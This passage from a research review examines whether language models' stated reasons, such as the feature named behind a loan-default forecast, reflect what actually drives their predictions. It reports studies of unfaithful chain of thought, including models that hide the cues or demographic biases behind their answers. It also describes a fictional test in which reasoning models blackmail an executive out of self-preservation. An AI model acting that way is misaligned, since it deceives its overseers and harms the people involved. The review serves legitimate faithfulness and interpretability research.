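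A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a forecast may change after a deletion for reasons unrelated to the missing column. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Repeated sampling largely solves this problem. Suppose a model forecasts default for 100 applicants, and ten are borderline cases that it gets right half the time. Even with identical prompts, the difference in accuracy between two runs has a standard deviation of

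$$\frac{\sqrt{2\times 10\times 0.5\times 0.5}}{100}\approx 2.2\text{ percentage points}$$

A two-point drop after deleting a column would then mean very little. Averaging 20 runs with the column and 20 without it reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points, so a two-point drop would be fairly good evidence. Rerunning the unchanged prompt also shows how much variation to expect with every column present.

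The named feature can vary between runs too. Suppose a model names income in six runs out of ten and the account balance in four, and deleting either column changes about the same number of forecasts. Each reply leaves out an important feature, but the replies together describe the model well. The definition of faithfulness in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) allows for this by comparing the effect of each concept in a question with how often the model's explanations mention it. The measure in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also uses many cases. It is the correlation between whether inserted text changes the decision and whether the explanation mentions that text.

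Deleting a column changes the prompt's text as well as its information, and models can respond to changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation that a person would ignore. Averaging more runs of the same two prompts measures the combined effect of the lost information and the changed text more precisely, but doesn't separate the two. In the entity resolution study, the main measurements varied by less than 5% over five repeats, yet the models' rankings changed considerably from one type of prompt to another. A researcher can estimate the effect of wording by making harmless edits, such as swapping two columns or deleting a meaningless row number. A feature's effect should be clearly larger than the effect of these edits and should persist across several versions of the prompt.

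Asking for an explanation can change a forecast, so a prediction made without an explanation may depend on different features from one made with it. STaDS used separate prompts for the predictions and the stated rankings, which could have contributed to the disagreement. The simplest precaution is to ask for both in one prompt, and to keep that prompt the same when a column is missing.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. For example, language models can still label a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. This makes it hard to know how a model reached its answer, but it is less of a problem for testing a claim about one feature. If a model names the account balance as the feature it relied on, but its forecasts stay the same without that column, the claim is doubtful.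 Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this interpretation. The main exception is when another column contains the same information, so a researcher should also delete overlapping columns together.

Finally, an altered row may look unnatural, and the model may respond to the oddity or refuse to answer. Deleting a field can make the row look incomplete, and replacing its value can create an impossible applicant. If both methods show that the model relies most on the same feature, that result is less likely to be due to unnatural inputs.

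## Does naming a feature first make the prediction depend on it?

Naming a feature before making a prediction lets the name influence the prediction, but the model can still ignore it. No published experiment appears to have replaced the feature a model named in its reasoning about a table row with another and then let the model continue to a prediction. The closest evidence comes from studies of question answering and of decisions about job and loan applicants. In those studies, written reasoning often affects the answer, but so do facts it leaves out, and an unmentioned fact can affect the answer more than the ones the model cites.

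### What the order allows

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the prediction depends on the written text, which is possible only when the text comes first. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model decided, which it can do even if written after the prediction. A bank that only wants an accurate account of a forecast therefore doesn't need the model to name a feature first.

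For a prompt *x*, a prediction *y* and two possible names *n* and *n′*, the effect of the name is

$$p(y\mid x,n)-p(y\mid x,n')$$

This is zero if the model ignores what it has written. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may have to write down intermediate results to solve a problem with many dependent steps (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Reasoning*). Predicting default from five columns may not require any intermediate results. The models that screened patients for kidney disease wrote none, replying with a single token.

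Explanations seem to affect the predictions that follow them. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models on three sets of language questions and found that the models tended to give more extreme probabilities when they explained first. But this doesn't show which part of an explanation mattered.

Even if naming a feature affects the prediction, another feature may affect it more. Suppose a model names account balance as the most predictive feature, then predicts whether each of 100 applicants will default. A researcher makes one change at a time and counts how many predictions change.

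| Change | Forecasts changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 2 |
| "Account balance" becomes "income" in the reply | 9 |
| The balance in the row becomes another applicant's | 14 |
| The income in the row becomes another applicant's | 31 |

Naming the balance has some influence on the model's forecasts, and so does the balance itself. But changing income alters twice as many forecasts as changing the balance, so the model did not name the feature it uses most.

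A feature can also affect the prediction by changing which name the model writes:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_n p(n\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,n)$$

Suppose the model names the balance in 60% of its replies about one applicant and income in 40%. It predicts a 20% risk of default after naming the balance and 50% after naming income, so its average forecast is 32%. A researcher then raises the applicant's income, and the model now names the balance in 90% of replies and income in 10%. If the risk it predicts after naming each feature stays the same, the average falls to 23%. A test that kept the feature named in each original reply would wrongly find that income had no effect.

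### Three tests for a named feature

The most direct test is to replace the feature name in the model's reply and let the model continue from there. For example, the researcher starts the reply with "The most predictive feature is income" instead of "The most predictive feature is account balance". If the prediction depends on the named feature, this replacement should change it more than rerunning the original reply or using a synonym such as "current balance" does.

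Inserting text can make the effect look smaller than it is, because the model may ignore or correct something it would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a fictional scenario where reasoning models could blackmail an executive. Inserted sentences that were handwritten or taken from other replies had effects close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated itself at the same point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail.

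Researchers can test this without inserting a feature name into the reply by collecting many replies to the same prompt. If the name is the first thing the model generates, chance alone decides which name appears in a given reply, so comparing forecasts after "income" and "balance" measures the effect of the name. This takes many replies. Even with 100 replies naming income and 400 naming the balance, and forecasts split about evenly between default and no default, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. The comparison fails if the model reasons before it names the feature, since that reasoning could influence both the name and the forecast.

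A researcher can also delete the reasoning and ask for the forecast without it. Deleting one sentence may not be enough, because the model can write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues regenerated the text until the idea did not return. In the blackmail scenario, removing statements about self-preservation took about one to four attempts and hardly changed the decision. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

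The remaining test is to change the value of each feature in the row in turn, then compare the named feature's effect on the prediction with the effects of the others. This measures how much the prediction relies on the feature, while replacing the name measures the influence of the written name. The changes should be comparable; for instance, each new value could be drawn from another applicant.

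*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why this kind of test needs controls. Six small open models chose between short profiles to answer questions such as which film's director died later, then explained what a rejected profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked again. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and added both sentences to a profile the model had not mentioned.

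In one group of three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the fact about 3.6 times as often. The difference was not significant in a second group of models, or in the first group with six options instead of four. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence shifted choices toward the profile containing it more when that was the rejected profile than when it was the unmentioned one. Editing a named item can therefore change a choice whatever the edit contains, so the harmless edits in a bank's test should include one to the named field, such as writing "$2,000.00" instead of "$2,000".

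### Decisions about applicants

Macar and colleagues also measured how a model's written reasons affect its decisions about job candidates. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT position. The résumé stayed the same while the name suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers used eight prompts on which the model's answers varied and generated 500 replies for each résumé and name. They restarted each reply once from every sentence, grouped similar sentences, and calculated the average change in the share of "yes" decisions after the model wrote a sentence from each group.

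Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified pushed the decision towards "no", as did some about skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. A sentence that names a feature could likewise match the forecast closely without influencing it.

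The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but its reasons varied with them. Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for White men, although the correlation was only 0.25. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these groups, and the link was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression did not test the effect of changing the sentences, so it shows only an association, but it suggests that written reasons can pass on the influence of a fact they never mention.

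In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on loan decisions that were missing from the reasoning of seven models. They took up to 2,500 synthetic applications, made two versions of each that differed in one attribute, and compared the decisions. They counted an influence as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

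The unmentioned influences changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version and acceptable in the other.

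These effects are small enough that the debt-to-income ratio could still be the main influence on most decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare the effects of the features the models did cite, so the experiment can't show whether the models named the most important one. The method also counts a denial as a mention, so it would not flag a case where a model wrote that religion was irrelevant but religion still changed its decision.

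Some evidence suggests that removing the reasoning would make hidden influences stronger. In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found effects of 6 to 12 points with the same résumés, and had found that chain of thought reduced the bias. This suggests that written reasoning changes decisions, but not that the decisions depend mainly on the qualifications it cites.

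### Hints and edited reasoning

Most experiments on chain of thought use multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One cue was an answer suggested by the user, and another was a set of worked examples whose correct option was always "(A)". Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points across a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

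In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model continue to an answer. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

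Reasoning models still often fail to mention hints that change their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint and looked at cases where adding one made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. With the same measure, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B.

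Inconsistencies also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Models sometimes answered "yes" to both, with a coherent argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The low rates for reasoning models are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can answer consistently while omitting an influence from its explanation.

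The most relevant results on feature naming come from medical questions. *Walk the Talk?* tested three models on 30 exam questions about patients, using prompts that asked for reasoning. The researchers removed one fact at a time and compared the effect on the model's answers with how often its explanations cited that fact. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks for the best long-term treatment. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results for three of the facts in that question. The effect is the change in the distribution of its answers, where 0 means no change.

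| Fact removed | Effect on answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

On one question, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model almost always cited two facts that had some effect and never cited the one with the largest effect. Over all 30 questions, the average correlation between effect and citation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Citations were therefore informative, but only a weak guide to which fact mattered most.

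### Omissions and faithfulness

A model's reasoning can be genuine even when it leaves out a cue. Macar and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a reply that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each starting point.

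The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. So the written reasoning affected the answer, even though the hint had biased that reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the view that a model picks an answer first and then invents a justification. Both could be partly right, since the hint also led the model to write arguments for the suggested answer.

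Omissions are also unavoidable when a prompt asks for only one feature. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out an influence, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence. A reply that names only the account balance is therefore incomplete if income has any effect. It makes more sense to test whether the named feature has an effect and whether any other feature has a larger one, but experiments that count unmentioned hints don't test either of these.

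*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects to planted hints for a different reason. Newer models are less easily misled by them, so these tests may find fewer failures even if explanations have not improved. The paper instead compares similar cases from real datasets. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Across the models, 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that all five models trying to predict the next answer got it wrong.

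### Reasoning inside the model

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that most reasoning takes place in a model's internal states and that the written text shows only part of it. Researchers can sometimes tell from those states whether an answer will be correct before the model writes the relevant steps. They have also improved reasoning by changing a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. In some tasks, models can link several facts internally before they write out the connection. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

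If this account is right, a model may form its forecast before it names a feature, and the named feature may only reflect that forecast. But written text can shape later internal states. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found that the internal representation at the start of a new step in mathematical reasoning depends on the preceding text. Wang accepts that visible steps can be essential when a task requires them, and presents this account as a working hypothesis, not a rule for every task.

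Wang also considers a third possibility, that written reasoning helps mainly by giving the model more computation. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit. Deleting the reasoning removes both its content and the extra computation, so it can't show which one matters. Replacing "balance" with "income" barely changes the length of the text, so a large change in the forecast would be good evidence that the content matters. If deleting the reasoning changes many forecasts but swapping the name changes few, the model probably benefits from the extra computation or from other parts of the text.

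### From questions to tables

The results from question answering show that a model's answer can be independent of its written reasoning, but the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens when a model names a feature first. The two tasks differ because a hint attributed to a professor is separate from the question, while every column in a bank's table may be legitimate evidence. A model that has learned not to cite irrelevant hints might still readily cite a column such as income.

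How much the model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the task. Predicting default from a few columns takes fewer steps that build on each other than solving an algebra problem, so it probably resembles the tasks on which editing the reasoning rarely changed the answer. Borderline applicants may be an exception. Macar and colleagues deliberately chose résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and in such cases a small influence from the reasoning can change the decision. A test of feature naming should therefore report results for clear-cut and borderline applicants separately.

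### Removing the unnamed features

A researcher can delete the features a model doesn't name instead of testing whether its forecast depends on them. In the method Luo and colleagues propose, the model first gives an answer and an explanation. A second model removes from the prompt any information the explanation doesn't cite. The original model then answers the shortened question without seeing its earlier reply.

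Luo and colleagues tested this method on questions where a hint had changed the answer. It raised the correlation between a hint's effect and its citation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Much of the improvement follows from the design, because a hint that is no longer in the prompt can't have an effect.

For the bank, this would mean asking the model for one feature and then showing it only that column. The forecast could no longer depend directly on the other columns, but it would lose any useful information they contain, and a poor choice of feature would make it less accurate. The model could also ignore the remaining column and give every applicant the same forecast, so the researcher would need to change the value in that column and see whether the forecast changes.

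## Can models learn to report what drives their choices?

Researchers can train a model to describe what information it uses, instead of restricting what it can use. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could report with moderate accuracy how much weight they gave each factor in their choices, and that training improved the reports. Other training methods have had smaller or narrower effects, and researchers disagree about whether accurate reports count as introspection.

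### Reporting random weights

Plunkett and colleagues gave each model the preferences of 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of a single kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five numerical features, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers drew a random weight between -100 and 100 for each feature. A negative weight means that the character prefers lower values.
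2. They used the weights to work out which of two options each character would choose, then fine-tuned the model on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
3. The model made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression estimated the weights it was using.
4. In separate conversations, the model imagined making such a choice and stated how heavily it weighted each feature, without giving the choice. The researchers averaged ten replies.

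The regression in the third step has the form

$$\log\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})}=\beta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values for feature *i*, the denominator is that feature's range, and $\beta_i$ is the estimated weight. These weights measure the model's reliance on each feature. They had a correlation of 0.84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well.

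The table shows the correlation between the weights the fine-tuned models used and the weights in various reports.

| Weights and reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, model's own report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, report from the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | -0.01 |
| Random weights, own report after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native weights, own report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
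| Native weights, own report after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, and the models couldn't guess his preferences from what most people like. Some common sense could have survived the fine-tuning and affected both the choices and the reports, but then the original models' reports should also have matched the weights, and they barely did. The models made their choices and reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices. They were also asked about their own weighting, whereas STaDS asked about the data.

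To train the models to report accurately, the researchers showed them the correct weights for 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, whose weights they had not seen. They then swapped the two groups. The resulting correlations are close to 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of people reporting their own weights.

Native weights are the ones a model uses without having been fine-tuned on a character's choices, such as when it picks a cereal for Jean Valjean. Common sense is a much more serious alternative explanation for accurate reports of these weights. A model that assumes people like cheap cereal could choose the cheaper box and separately report a large weight on price, without any access to how it chose. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suggest this explanation for a similar result, in which models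 reported their weights better than chance before any fine-tuning. The 2025 experiment didn't have a different model guess the native weights, which would have been a useful control.

The improvement for native weights could also come partly from the model learning how to use the scale. A model might give noise a weight of 70 because noise matters, when the correct answer is -70 because less noise is better. Training examples with negative weights would correct this mistake and raise the correlation, even if the model learned nothing new about its choices.

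### Naming the heaviest feature

A correlation near 0.5 leaves plenty of room for naming the wrong feature. Suppose a model uses and reports these weights when choosing condos:

| Feature | Weight used | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 | 30 |
| Ceiling height | 40 | 80 |
| Natural light | 0 | -60 |
| Distance to shops | -60 | -50 |
| Age of building | -80 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.54, the same as GPT-4o's. The model would name ceiling height as its most important feature, although floor area has two and a half times the weight.

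How often the feature with the largest reported weight, ignoring signs, is actually the heaviest depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose each reported weight has a 50% chance of being exactly right and is otherwise a random number from the same range. The expected correlation between reported and actual weights is then 0.5, and the largest reported weight belongs to the heaviest feature about 49% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If 75% of the reported weights are exact, the correlation is 0.75 and the rate rises to about 71%. If every report is somewhat wrong, the rates are probably lower. Plunkett and colleagues published correlations but not the share of decisions for which the model identified the heaviest feature.

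Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well models without special training report what drives their choices. Four models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four features rated low, medium or high, and then named the most important feature. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones. The models named the feature that contributed most in the regression 61% of the time.

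That figure needs two adjustments. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, its top feature supports the option the model rejected, so a model that names a feature favouring its own choice can't match it. If the models always named such a feature, they matched the regression in about 76% of the cases it predicted correctly. But often only one or two features favour the chosen option, which makes guessing easier. If the researchers sampled the ratings evenly, a random pick from those features would match at least 59% of the time. The models' answers are therefore informative, but less so than a comparison with 25% would suggest.

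Turning on thinking helped GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B on all three topics, by an average of 11 percentage points. Ministral-3-14B did worse with thinking, but its thinking version is a separately trained model, and its choices were also harder to predict.

Stated reasons can look more faithful when averaged over many choices. The 2026 audit *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* compared how often models mentioned each hotel feature with how much it affected their recommendations. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85 for every model. Yet a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2% of the influence.

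### Predicting related cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judged explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's answers, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from tables such as the Pima diabetes data. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features on most of the datasets. The observer, another language model, knew the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

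$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the error rate falls from 30% to 20%, which is a gain of a third. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Averaged over models, the gain was 43% on the Pima data but 6% on moral dilemmas.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

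| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped the observer more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other models' explanations still provided 88–95% of the gain, so most of what helps the observer seems to be knowledge that different models share, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease.

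The remaining advantage could have several sources. Reasoning models may have used their hidden chain of thought when writing the explanation. This can't explain the advantage for Gemma 3, which doesn't produce a hidden chain of thought, but its advantage was the smallest. A model's explanation may also reflect its particular beliefs about medicine, which also guide its answer to the second case. The explanation would then help predict the second answer even if the model had no access to how it reached the first.

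*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations helped, but it used related questions written for the study instead of real cases.

### Training for consistent explanations

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models to base their explanations on the same parts of the prompt as their answers. Their models were two small versions of Llama, which answered multiple-choice questions. The method has four steps:

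1. The model answers a question, and LIME estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to that answer.
2. The model writes five explanations of the answer, and LIME does the same for each explanation.
3. A program calculates the rank correlation between the answer's word scores and each explanation's.
4. The researchers train the model to prefer the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. This technique is called direct preference optimisation.

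On one set of commonsense questions, training raised the larger model's average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of five explanations from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy changed little. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best explanations lowered the average to 0.11, so training had to include the bad examples too. Before any training, the best of the five explanations already averaged 0.31, so generating several and keeping the best would have helped more than training did, though it requires running LIME each time.

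The effect hardly appeared in a third model, Qwen2.5, where the worst-of-five correlation went from 0.1083 to 0.1087. The improvement also did not carry over to other ways of measuring word importance. On the commonsense questions, LIME and a gradient method chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A model trained to match one of these methods may therefore not be more faithful in general.

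The measure also doesn't account for what the explanation means. It records which words in the prompt made the explanation more likely, so the explanation "income did not affect my forecast" could depend strongly on the word "income". A bank would also need to check whether the claim is true.

Researchers have no supply of perfectly faithful explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful" for this reason, and builds them from the words that an attribution method marks as influential. *Self-CTRL* (2026) avoids needing such examples by rewarding explanations that help a separate judge predict the model's behaviour.

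Another option is to train models on questions whose answers can be checked. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour in models' replies, edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

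Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions about new behaviours, prompts from a different source, and hints planted in questions, which were not part of the training. This improvement was broader than in earlier work. They cite *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), where a method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

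Training models to write open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results. Instead of asking a trained model which feature mattered most, a bank might therefore do better to ask whether the model's forecast would change if the applicant's income were lower. The bank could also lower the income and rerun the model, which would give the correct answer without any training.

### Replication on open models

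Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random weights on five sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model. All five learned to choose according to the weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report them accurately. The reports from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions correlated negatively with the weights they used.

Accurate reports also appeared much later in training than accurate choices. In a tuned version of the largest model, the weights behind the choices correlated at 0.82 with the random weights after 1,000 training steps, but reported and used weights correlated at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had picked this version from 15 training settings partly for the accuracy of its reports, so 0.83 is not a typical result. Gemma 4 didn't show this delay, but it too gave accurate reports only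 in its larger version, and only with some settings. A model that follows a rule well may therefore be unable to report it, and success in one experiment is weak evidence about other models.

Because these models are open, Atkinson and colleagues could also examine their internals. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on the choices of one new character, with one add-on on top of the 1,000-step model and the other on top of the 3,000-step model. They then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In a follow-up test, the parts that mattered most for one task reproduced more of the other task's behaviour in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

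This suggests that accurate reports and choices draw on some of the same stored information. But the two groups also differed in how long the underlying model had trained, which could affect the similarity. In the 1,000-step model, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20 across 100 characters, barely distinguishable from zero. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably show whether a particular report is accurate.

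### Is this introspection?

Plunkett and colleagues use "introspection" to mean accurate information about a model's internal operations that comes from access to those operations. They don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model to choose small condos and, separately, that Macbeth likes small condos. The model's report would then be correct without depending on the process that made the choice. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. They compare it to a person who reads that a mental shortcut is common and correctly guesses that they use it too.

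If a bank retrains a model to rely less on income, a report that depends on the process behind the model's forecasts should change too, but a report based on a separately stored fact could stay the same and become false. Morris and Plunkett argue that reports grounded in the process are also more likely to remain accurate in unfamiliar situations.

The evidence for introspection is that models can report random weights, which they couldn't guess from common sense, and that later experiments found some overlap between the parts of the model used for choosing and reporting. The overlap is evidence that reporting doesn't completely bypass the parts used for choosing. But it doesn't show that the model observes its own decisions, because it could look up the same fact about Macbeth for both tasks.

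Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an introspective report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and that the model must represent those states as its own. They think the experiment with random weights is well controlled for the first requirement but leaves the second open. In their own tests, some models could apparently detect when researchers had altered their internal activity, but these models also reported such alterations when researchers had manipulated only the prompt.

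*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a different standard for introspection, based partly on computation. A model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. Reports of random weights would probably not meet this standard if the outsider can query the model, because Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from 16 one-token choices but averaged 24 longer replies to get the model's report.

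Training may make models' reports depend more directly on their internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) altered models' internal signals during training and taught the models to report them. This improved reports, particularly on unfamiliar data, and the ability carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers absent from the training.
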